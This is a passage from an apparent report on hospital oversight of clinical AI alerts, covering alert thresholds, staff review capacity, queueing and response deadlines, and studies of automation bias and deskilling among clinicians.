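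Ranking is harder on a ward than in a table, because alerts arrive through the day and nurses can rank only those already waiting. It also fails if each alert interrupts them. If they need two minutes to return to their work each time, 45.6 interruptions use up 91 of the 180 minutes, which leaves time for about nine reviews. Even if they pick the highest scores, they can count on finding only about 2.6 true cases. With the higher threshold and the same two minutes lost per interruption, they could review 15 alerts and find 4.3 cases. Ranking therefore works best as a silent list that nurses open when they are ready, as long as they open it often enough.

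With an average of 16.6 alerts a day, some shifts will also get more alerts than the nurses can review. Each of the three daily shifts has time for six reviews and gets 5.5 alerts on average. If alerts arrive at random, nearly a third of shifts will get more than six. If nobody reviews the extra alerts later, the nurses will find about 4.2 cases a day instead of 4.8. Real alerts are likely to cluster more than random ones, since Wong and colleagues saw most of them soon after admission. A hospital should therefore set its threshold so that an average shift has some review time to spare.

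A hospital should also use its own accuracy figures. The example's specificity of 0.97 at 60% sensitivity is slightly better than the best of the four health systems achieved with the Epic model. With that system's specificity of 0.96, the invented hospital would get 20.5 alerts a day, and nurses reviewing 18 of them at random would find 4.2 cases. With the worst site's specificity of 0.83, it would get 71 alerts a day, and the nurses would find 1.2 cases. These figures are rough because the studies measured accuracy per hospital stay, not per day, but a hospital with the worst site's accuracy should question whether to use the alert at all.

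### Does a limit hide patients who could be treated?

The usual way to choose a threshold doesn't consider staff time. Net benefit is a measure that gives credit for each true case and subtracts a penalty for each false alert:

net benefit = true cases found − (false alerts reviewed × penalty)

The penalty reflects how many unneeded reviews the hospital would accept to find one more case. If it would accept 20, the penalty is 1/20. If nurses can review every alert, the lower threshold scores 6.4 − 39.2/20 = 4.4 and the higher one scores 4.8 − 11.8/20 = 4.2, so the hospital should choose the lower. If they can review only 18 alerts a day, chosen at random, the lower threshold scores 2.5 − 15.5/20, or about 1.8. The higher one still scores 4.2, which makes it the better choice. A supplier who recommends a threshold from a net benefit curve has usually assumed that staff will act on every alert,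 so the hospital should ask how the recommendation changes if they can't.

A clinician could still object to the higher threshold because it removes alerts for 1.6 deteriorating patients a day, about 580 a year, some of whom may die of something treatable. The table also omits two ways that alerts might get attention under the lower threshold. A nurse passing the screen might notice an alert that nobody reviewed properly, and staff worried about a patient might drop other work to look at an extra alert.

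The lower threshold also leaves patients without help. Nurses who review alerts at random never reach 3.9 of its 6.4 true alerts a day. Those patients are harder to see in a report because the software flagged them, so a manager can still record the sensitivity as 80%. With the higher threshold, the software doesn't flag the patients who are missed, so the hospital has to report a lower sensitivity.

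The objection is strongest as an argument for more staff. Reviewing all 45.6 alerts would take 290 minutes a day more than reviewing the 16.6 under the higher threshold. Nurses would find 1.6 more cases in that time, or one for every three hours of work, and many hospitals would think that a good use of their time. The limit should therefore reflect the staff the hospital has now and be loosened when the hospital adds people, for instance through a dedicated response team.

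Limits may also suppress alerts for some groups of patients more than for others. With one threshold for everyone, the model that Tuttle and colleagues tested caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. The younger group had only 54 cases, so its figure is uncertain. If young patients tend to get lower scores, raising the threshold could remove more of their alerts. The invented hospital should keep recording the alerts it no longer sends and have someone check each month which patients they were for and whether staff treated those patients in time.

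### What happened when hospitals cut alerts

The best trial of fewer alerts included 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, had the units switch, in random order, to software that warned only about drug interactions with a high risk in intensive care. After adjustment, doctors gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 drug administrations (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, patients also had shorter stays in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations.

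This result is evidence against the fear that fewer warnings lead to more dangerous prescribing. But the main result counts risky combinations, not injuries. Also, only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. The other four went from none to a short list, so part of the benefit may have come from adding good alerts instead of removing bad ones.

Other studies have measured clinicians' behaviour rather than patient outcomes. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month and saw no significant change in what doctors prescribed. Those alerts probably weren't protecting anyone, though a rare and serious error might not show up in such a large total. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86% after staff retired the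 irrelevant ones, which is a modest improvement.

More precise rules can sometimes remove most alerts. Naeem and colleagues cite a system that warns about drug interactions that raise potassium, which cut its alerts by 92.8% by taking each patient's risk into account. They expected their proposed changes at their own hospital in Jeddah to remove 32% of the most severe alerts, but had not yet tried them.

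These examples all concern drug alerts, where a rule can often identify a useless warning in advance. No comparable trial has measured deaths or treatment delays after limiting AI deterioration alerts. A hospital that raises its alert threshold should therefore compare outcomes such as cardiac arrests on the wards and delays to antibiotics before and after the change.

### One limit for all systems

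Because all of a hospital's AI systems use the same staff time, the hospital needs a single limit on how many minutes per shift each group of staff spends on alerts, as well as an alert threshold for each product. This is a proposal based on the evidence above, since research has not established the best number of alerts. Without a limit, staff may restrict alerts themselves. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies on alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, and in some studies nursing staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms.

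The limit needs one owner, such as a chief nursing informatics officer, with the authority to switch off an alert that another department wants. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026), a review, concludes that staff's skill with technology cannot make up for poor staffing or unclear accountability. It also advises measuring software alerts separately from bedside monitor alarms, because staff configure and answer them differently. The owner should still know both totals, since the same nurse may have to respond to both alerts and alarms.

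Duplicates are the easiest alerts to remove. If the sepsis model and the deterioration score both flag a patient within the hour, the nurse needs one message that mentions both. If a nurse and a doctor get the same alert, the hospital should decide which of them acts. Repeats need more care because they can be useful. Clinicians in the New York study overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient if they had overridden it before, but only 52% if they had accepted it. A sensible rule would therefore silence repeats sooner after an override than after an acceptance.

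A quiet period blocks further alerts about a patient for some hours after one has gone out. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour quiet period with the Epic model and found that it substantially reduced the number of alerts, although most of those that remained were still false. Tuttle and colleagues found that eight hours of silence made the model worse at separating patients who would soon develop sepsis from those who wouldn't. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers think that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, started quiet periods that blocked the true alerts.

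The invented hospital could let the software send a new alert during the silence if the patient's score rises by a set amount or a new laboratory result is much worse. It should first test this rule on old records, counting both the alerts it prevents and the true ones it delays. The length of the silence should also depend on the nurse's judgement. Eight hours may be reasonable if she has examined the patient and found a harmless cause, but not if she only dismissed the message.

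Some alerts can appear without interrupting anyone. The Seoul hospital shows drug warnings in the line where the doctor types the order, and the doctor can continue without responding. Doctors there overrode 61.9% of the warnings, which is well within the usual range, so the design neither solved the problem nor led doctors to ignore every warning. But *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded much more to interruptive alerts than to silent ones. A hospital should therefore keep interruptions for patients who need someone within minutes and put less urgent alerts on a list. Somebody must have time to read that list, and the hospital should count that time towards the limit.

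Finally, each new alert has to fit the budget before it goes live. Rather than rely on the supplier's estimate, the hospital should run the software silently for several weeks, as the Boston hospitals did with the Epic model, and count the alerts that staff would have received. Suppose a department at the invented hospital wants a fall-risk alert that turns out to fire five times a day and takes four minutes to review. That would take 20 minutes a day, but the response nurses have only 14 left after the 16.6 deterioration alerts, before any allowance for interruptions. The department can narrow the alert, persuade the owner to retire another one, or pay for more nursing time. The hospital should repeat the count after every software update, because a new version can send more alerts even if nobody has changed the threshold.

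## Staff the review so that someone answers in time

With the higher alert threshold, the invented hospital's 16.6 deterioration alerts a day fit into the response nurses' 180 minutes. But a nurse may still not be free when an alert arrives. If each nurse's 60 minutes all fell in the last hour of her eight-hour shift, a patient who triggered an alert in the first hour would wait at least six hours. Six ten-minute slots spread evenly over the shift would cut the average wait to 40 minutes, provided no alert had to queue behind another.

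### A queue with one reviewer

How long alerts wait depends on the arrival rate (the number of alerts per hour) and the review time. Together they give utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. The deadline is the latest moment at which a review can start and still help the patient. For a reviewer who does nothing else, the standard formulas are:

utilisation = alerts per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

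mean wait = minutes per review × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

share waiting longer than t minutes = utilisation × e^(−(1 − utilisation) × t ÷ minutes per review)

| Alerts per hour (illustrative, 10-minute reviews) | Utilisation | Mean wait | Share waiting over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2 minutes | 1% |
| 2 | 33% | 5 minutes | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 20 minutes | 25% |
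| 5 | 83% | 50 minutes | 51% |

At five alerts an hour, half the alerts wait more than 30 minutes, even though an attention budget would show the reviewer with ten minutes to spare in an average hour. This happens because she can't save spare minutes from a quiet spell for a busy one. If a hospital wants 95% of alerts opened within 30 minutes, it can send one reviewer only about two an hour. Those alerts take up a third of her time, and she can spend the rest only on work she can drop at once.

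The formulas assume that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely around ten minutes, and that the reviewer handles alerts in order, without breaks or other duties. The assumption about review times is pessimistic. If every review took exactly ten minutes, mean waits would be half as long.

The other assumptions mostly make the waits look too short. Real alerts cluster, for instance when a batch of laboratory results raises several patients' scores at once. If three alerts an hour arrived in pairs, the mean wait would rise from 10 minutes to 20, and if they arrived in threes it would be 30. The daily workload would be the same in each case, so a hospital needs to record waits hour by hour. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on operations research, lists signs of an unstable queue among the warnings organisations should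 monitor when they give AI systems more independence.

The invented hospital gets only 0.7 alerts an hour, so alerts would seldom queue behind each other if answering them were the response nurse's only job. Her other duties cause most of the delay. On a bad shift, breaks and emergencies make her unavailable a quarter of the time.

### Who should answer

The bedside nurse is closest to the patient and can repeat a doubtful reading. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes an emergency department that sent its alerts to nurses because they open patients' charts often. A physician there may have 15 to 20 patients and may never see an alert that appears only in an open chart. Nurses passed about 55% of the alerts on to physicians, and those patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time. The difference may be partly because the nurses passed on the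 clearest cases.

But bedside nurses have other patients. In *Outcomes of Vital Sign Monitoring of an Acute Surgical Cohort*, ward nurses responded to 58 of 78 alerts from wearable sensors, and 13 of those responses were "no action taken". Poor staffing was one of the reported obstacles.

The treating physician knows the patient's history and can order treatment immediately, but may be treating someone else. A rapid response team consists of critical care staff who go to any ward where a patient is getting worse. The team has the right skills and expects to be called away, but it usually doesn't know the patient, and one emergency can occupy the whole team.

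A remote central team can shorten waits by sharing one queue of alerts. If two reviewers have separate queues and each receives five alerts an hour, an alert waits 50 minutes on average. If they share one queue that receives ten an hour, the average wait falls to 23 minutes. *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management* lists a Kaiser Permanente programme in which a remote team of nurses monitors patients in 21 hospitals in Northern California.

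Remote reviewers can't examine the patient, so someone on the ward often has to do a second review, and the hospital should count the minutes for both. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, said in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Ward staff must still assess each one, he said, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. His estimate is informal, and Kaiser says it rigorously tests its tools. If he is right, these alerts are much more accurate than those from the Epic sepsis models, but his colleagues still have trouble trusting them.

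### Sepsis Watch and TREWS

In November 2018, Duke University Hospital launched a sepsis alert system called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department and assigned a dedicated reviewer to the alerts. An earlier alert system had worn staff out without improving outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how a response nurse elsewhere in the hospital monitored the department's patients on a tablet. When the software flagged a patient, she read the chart and phoned the attending physician, who had to confirm the need for treatment before she moved the patient to the treatment list.

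The hospital agreed that the ideal volume for one nurse was up to four high-risk alerts an hour. If each alert took ten minutes, a quarter of the alerts would wait more than half an hour at that rate. The actual load was much lighter, at about 21 patients a day, of whom 14 met the criteria for sepsis and seven were at high risk.

The nurse then had to reach the physician, which could take longer than her own review. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven physicians for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). One nurse said it could take an hour or two to reach a physician who was busy with a resuscitation. Physicians disliked the interruptions but said that a call got their attention, while they were likely to ignore automatic messages. Nurses learned to group several patients into one call and to avoid phoning just before a shift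 change. They also sometimes waited for more information to appear in the record before calling, which used up part of the early warning. A deadline should therefore run from the alert to the treatment decision, not just until the first reviewer opens the alert.

Duke made several changes to shorten this chain. The record began to show which physician was covering each patient. Response nurses phoned treatment reminders directly to the bedside nurse instead of relaying them through a charge nurse. Duke also dropped the call to any physician who had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

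Sendak and colleagues did not report whether patients did better. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, says the system improved adherence to sepsis treatment guidelines, but the percentages it quotes are Duke's figures from before the launch.

Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, at five hospitals. They reported in Nature Medicine that patients were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. They adjusted for how ill the patients were, but did not randomise them to fast or slow responses. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the case is clearer or the ward is quieter, and either could also improve a patient's chances. The result supports prompt answers but does not establish how many lives faster ones would save.

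### The Deterioration Index in 11 hospitals

A newer study comes from RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey. Its hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores each patient from 0 to 100 using vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that the group chose to alert response teams instead of the attending physician or bedside nurse, to limit administrative work and prevent delays.

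*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes software that messages the response team's phones when a patient's score passes 60. The software doesn't send the message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or a sepsis alert within the past six hours.

Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues published the results in NEJM AI in 2026. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. After the hospitals introduced the system, the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of their hospital stays that included a response team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

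A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall in deaths the alerts caused, because other things may have changed at the same time. The unadjusted figures imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, compared with 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. The later patients were therefore probably at somewhat lower risk to begin with, and adjustment can remove only the differences that hospitals record. The group was also still finishing its move to Epic's record system in 2024, when it introduced the index across its hospitals.

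The group of high-risk patients may have changed too, since the score depends on what staff enter in the record. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 high-risk patients and 231 of them die. If staff then record vital signs more often and the software flags 242 more patients with milder illness, all of whom survive, mortality in the group falls from 23.1% to 18.6% although no lives were saved. Risk adjustment would probably correct for some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

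The size of the benefit also suggests that the extra calls weren't the only cause. The adjusted result was about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, while about 12 more stays per 100 had a team call. If those calls explained the whole benefit, more than one in four would have had to save a life. Some of the benefit may have come from earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the teams.

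Pennic treats the steady number of intensive care transfers as proof that early visits prevented unnecessary transfers. They may have, but the number would also stay level if the intensive care units were already full.

Other studies use stronger comparisons. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) examined the same index in 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. It used a regression discontinuity design, which in effect compares patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with similar patients just below it. The alerts went to nurses and physicians who followed a joint procedure. The risk of a response team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alerts. Strictly, this result applies only to patients near the threshold.

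Here a response team call counted as a bad outcome, but in New Jersey more calls were part of the plan. Both can make sense, because ward staff who act early may not need the team, while an alert sent to the team is meant to bring it sooner. So a hospital can't judge its fallback by the number of calls alone.

Randomisation is the best way to deal with changes over time, because those changes affect both groups. A trial summarised in NEJM Journal Watch randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to work with or without a warning system based on nurses' entries in patient records. Mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The trial used different software from the New Jersey study, so it doesn't confirm that result, but it shows that a hospital group can test such a system properly. A group that plans to introduce alerts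 one hospital at a time can choose the order at random, as the Dutch intensive care units did with drug alerts.

### A name for every hour

In *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* (Southwick, 2026), Andy Anderson, the chief medical officer of RWJBarnabas, says that it had to provide a full, standardised response team at all hours. This is expensive because filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about 4.5 nurses who each work 37.5 hours. If leave, sickness and training take a fifth of their time, the hospital needs 5.6 nurses.

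For each hour of the week, the rota should name one reviewer for each kind of output, and a deputy. A job title or a shared inbox isn't enough, because everyone can assume that someone else has opened the alert. The invented hospital adopts these rules:

| Output (illustrative) | Reviewer | Deputy | Deadline | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alert | Response nurse | Senior nurse on another ward | Answer within 5 minutes, see the patient within 30 | Software calls the deputy at 5 minutes and the on-call intensive care doctor at 15 |
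| Discharge summary | Discharging doctor | Ward doctor with review time left | One hour before the patient leaves | Senior ward doctor reassigns it |
| Flagged blood-test order | Ward doctor | On-call doctor | Before the next blood round | On-call doctor decides |

The deputy for alerts comes from another ward so that she is less likely to be busy at the same time as the response nurse. On a bad shift, a quarter of the alerts arrive when the nurse can't answer. If the deputy is also busy a quarter of the time, independently of the nurse, about 6% of alerts reach neither. If the deputy worked on the response team and half the nurse's emergencies and breaks also occupied her, the figure would be 12.5%. The deputy also needs about 14 minutes set aside for this work on a bad shift, and she needs information about the patients. *Implementation of a Multidevice Telemonitoring Program for Home-Based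 Nursing Care in Quebec* quotes a nurse who said she "just did the bare minimum" when she covered for colleagues and got alerts about patients she didn't know.

Hospitals have used deadlines of this length for other warnings. In *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock*, where the alerts came from fixed rules, a nurse completed a first assessment within five minutes and the core team reached the bedside within 15. Staff had to record when the alert arrived, when the nurse finished the assessment and when she told the physician. A manager can use these times to see whether a late response was due to the nurse's workload or to trouble reaching the physician.

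*Systems for recognition and response to deteriorating emergency department patients*, a literature review, found similar limits, with a medical review due within 5 or 15 minutes and, in one system, a discussion with a senior doctor within 30. Only two of the studies it covers compared outcomes with and without such a system, and neither found a significant improvement. The hospital therefore has to set the deadline by clinical judgement of how fast the patient could come to harm. It should record how often staff meet the deadline, separately for nights and weekends, because a good daytime record can hide calls that go unanswered at night. It should also decide separately, and in advance, what the AI may still do when no reviewer is on duty.

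Quiet periods after an alert can undermine escalation. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes a deterioration tool that pages staff and then mutes all pages about that patient for six hours. If the nurse misses the page during a resuscitation, the tool pages no one again during that time, even though nobody has seen the patient. The invented hospital therefore starts the quiet period only when someone has answered and keeps escalating until then. The RWJBarnabas rule that suppresses a message after a recent sepsis alert carries a similar risk if nobody responded to that alert.

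Nurses also need to hand over open alerts when shifts change. At Duke, the outgoing nurse handed over the Sepsis Watch tablet, and responsibility for it, every 12 hours. *Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* proposes that each alert carry a status, such as assessed, escalated, or deferred with a reason, so that it isn't lost in an inbox. The incoming nurse should also hear what the last check found and when the next one is due. At the invented hospital, the outgoing nurse stays responsible for an open alert until a colleague accepts it by name.

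### Authority to refuse

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman who arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

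This is Hart's account, and the hospital said it couldn't comment on a specific case. If his account is accurate, he had seen the alert, examined the patient and recognised the problem, but the outcome still depended on his willingness to defy an instruction and on a physician being within earshot. At the invented hospital, review would catch about 22 errors in 100 instead of 39 if colleagues overruled so many objections that staff acted in time on only 50% of the errors they recognised, instead of 90%.

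Sometimes the reviewer needs the authority to insist on treatment. One Sepsis Watch nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that she didn't argue when a physician wasn't worried about sepsis, because the physician knew the patient and she was only looking at a screen. Deferring to the physician is usually sensible, but if the alert is right and the physician is wrong, the nurse's review achieves nothing unless she can ask someone else to look.

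A broad right to refuse could dangerously delay treatment. Sepsis can kill quickly, and hospitals use protocols partly so that staff don't lose time debating each step. The woman in Hart's story needed treatment urgently, so withholding the fluids without giving her something else would have left her in danger. A refusal should therefore pause only the disputed step and immediately bring in someone who can choose an alternative.

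At the invented hospital, any nurse or doctor may pause an action prompted by an AI alert if she gives a clinical reason, such as "dialysis patient, fluid risk". The on-call doctor must see the patient or speak to the nurse within five minutes, while the rest of the treatment continues. If a nurse believes that a doctor has wrongly dismissed an alert, she can call the intensive care doctor directly. The hospital doesn't discipline staff for refusing in good faith, even if the alert turns out to be right.

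## Help reviewers notice when the AI is wrong

Adam Hart could challenge the sepsis alert because he had seen his patient's dialysis catheter. A reviewer with the same time and authority may still accept a wrong output if nothing makes her doubt it. In the invented hospital example, recognising an error is the least likely of the four review steps to succeed, with a probability of 0.6.

Several effects keep reviewers from recognising errors. Automation bias can lead a doctor to accept an output she would otherwise have questioned. Anchoring pulls her judgement towards the first answer she sees. Her vigilance, or ability to keep watching for errors, declines when they are rare. And if software does a task for her for months, she may lose some of the skill she needs to check the software's work, which researchers call deskilling.

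Human advice can mislead doctors in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy fell about equally in both cases, so reminding doctors that the advice comes from a computer probably won't protect them.

### Why a better AI makes its errors harder to catch

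Suppose a tool answers yes or no, and a doctor who judges the same cases alone is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, one of them must be wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the AI is the one at fault is:

chance the AI is wrong = (AI error rate × doctor's accuracy) ÷ [(AI error rate × doctor's accuracy) + (AI accuracy × doctor's error rate)]

If a doctor and an AI tool are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the doctor has a 50% chance of being right when they disagree. If the tool improves to 99%, that chance falls to 8%, because most disagreements now come from the doctor's own mistakes. A doctor who always defers to the tool will then be right more often than one who always insists, but she will catch none of the tool's errors, which is why the hospital wanted a reviewer.

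A reviewer can judge the AI's output better if she has evidence that settles the question. If the medication chart lists a blood thinner and the discharge summary doesn't, the AI's usual accuracy doesn't matter.

Reviewers also get little practice at spotting errors when errors are rare. Each ward physician at the invented hospital checks about six summaries a day. If 5% contain a serious error, she encounters one every three or four working days. If only 0.5% do, she encounters one about every 33 working days, and by then she may be reading quickly. AHRQ describes a similar pattern, in which people grow less alert as they monitor a reliable system.

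The more accurate tool is still safer overall. If a tool makes 10 errors in 100 outputs and reviewers catch 39% of them, about six get through. If it makes only one error in 100, at most one gets through, even if reviewers catch nothing. The danger is that the hospital keeps assuming reviewers catch 39% of errors and gives the tool more autonomy on that basis.

### A failing AI and 40 heart sounds

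*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI system getting worse. The researchers asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors.

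Participants heard the sounds in four blocks of ten. The AI was right about nine sounds in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the sound and its picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each sound. The other half had to give their own answer first and could then change it, a technique known as cognitive forcing.

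Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the group that judged the sounds before seeing the AI's answers, the accuracy of those first judgments did not change significantly. The later sounds were therefore no harder for this group, and they lost accuracy by changing right answers to wrong ones.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it at the start. Participants' confidence in their own first answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that a doctor who keeps disagreeing with a tool she believes is 96% accurate may conclude that she is the one making mistakes.

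Afterwards, six participants (12.5%) mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) did when asked directly about changes in the system. The early decline would have been hard to notice. If a doctor gets 80% of the sounds right on her own and her mistakes are independent of the AI's, she will disagree with it on about three of the first ten sounds, then four, five and eight in the next three sets of ten. Software that counts disagreements across many doctors could detect the step from three to four, and Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to spot such malfunctions.

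In the first block, the AI was right nine times out of ten, but participants were right only 81% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than they would have done alone. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: people with the AI do better than the AI alone, or they at least do no worse than people without it. Participants missed the first standard when the AI was accurate and the second when it was inaccurate.

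The laboratory setting limits what hospitals can conclude. Participants had no patient to examine, no vital signs and no other work to do. The AI's performance fell steeply and always in the same order, whereas a real system might get slightly worse over months. The study also can't separate the effects of the AI's total failure in the last block from those of the mismatched pictures. It found no effect of experience, but with only 11 experienced doctors, it could have missed a moderate one. The researchers expect fatigue and time pressure to make the task harder in practice, although a doctor who knows the patient would have more evidence.

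### Misleading marks, drafts and diagnoses

An earlier experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, and saw a suggested rating for each that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced radiologists 25% and very experienced radiologists 46%.

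All three groups scored about 80% in the comparison condition. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes that as their accuracy with correct advice, so the figure doesn't show how they would have done without advice. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of AI products in clinical use. This gave readers more chances to grow suspicious, so in practice they might follow a rare error even more readily. But they also knew that no patient depended on their answers, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

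Experience seems to protect radiologists from AI errors, but how much is uncertain. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal 63% of the time without the marks and 23% with them. The rate did not change among very experienced readers, but each group made only 30 such readings, so very experienced readers may still be susceptible. The drop among inexperienced readers matters on wards where junior doctors check most of the discharge summaries.

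Reviewers can also take the absence of a mark as reassurance. *Augmentation or erosion* reports on ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service who interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but its result is relevant to any screen that highlights some things and not others.

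A wrong sentence in an AI-drafted message looks much like a correct one. Schlicker and colleagues cite Biro and colleagues (2025), who studied AI-drafted replies to primary care patients, as earlier evidence on incorrect AI support in medicine. In simulations that Ratwani described, most physicians missed an error in such a draft, which suggests that missed errors could be common. But doctors also make mistakes in replies they write themselves, so a count of missed errors can't show whether drafts make messages less safe.

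Newer trials have tested diagnostic advice from large language models. *Augmentation or erosion* describes one in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases with a language model available. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the model's suggestions for three cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course didn't prevent the harm, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

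*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens and suggests diagnoses during a consultation. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The physicians listed the correct diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

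When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time. Physicians who couldn't see it made the same mistake 39% of the time, because some cases are hard for both people and software. A hospital that blamed automation bias for every shared mistake would overestimate its effect. The 17-percentage-point difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). The physicians couldn't look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a real clinic. At least one author was affiliated with the tool's maker.

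Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that they took 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without, not a significant difference. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a similar gap appeared in the first block of the heart-sound study. Only making reviewers more suspicious could therefore lower accuracy when the AI is good, so they need help telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

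### Does using AI weaken doctors' skills?

Most direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the following three months, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

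Other changes at the centres could explain some or all of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and their total rose from 795 examinations to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might be responsible. The researchers also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

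Two other results make this finding harder to interpret. Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of later examinations. This was lower than their earlier unaided rate, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Either the AI did not make up for a loss of skill, or the later patients or working conditions were different. The number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, stayed the same.

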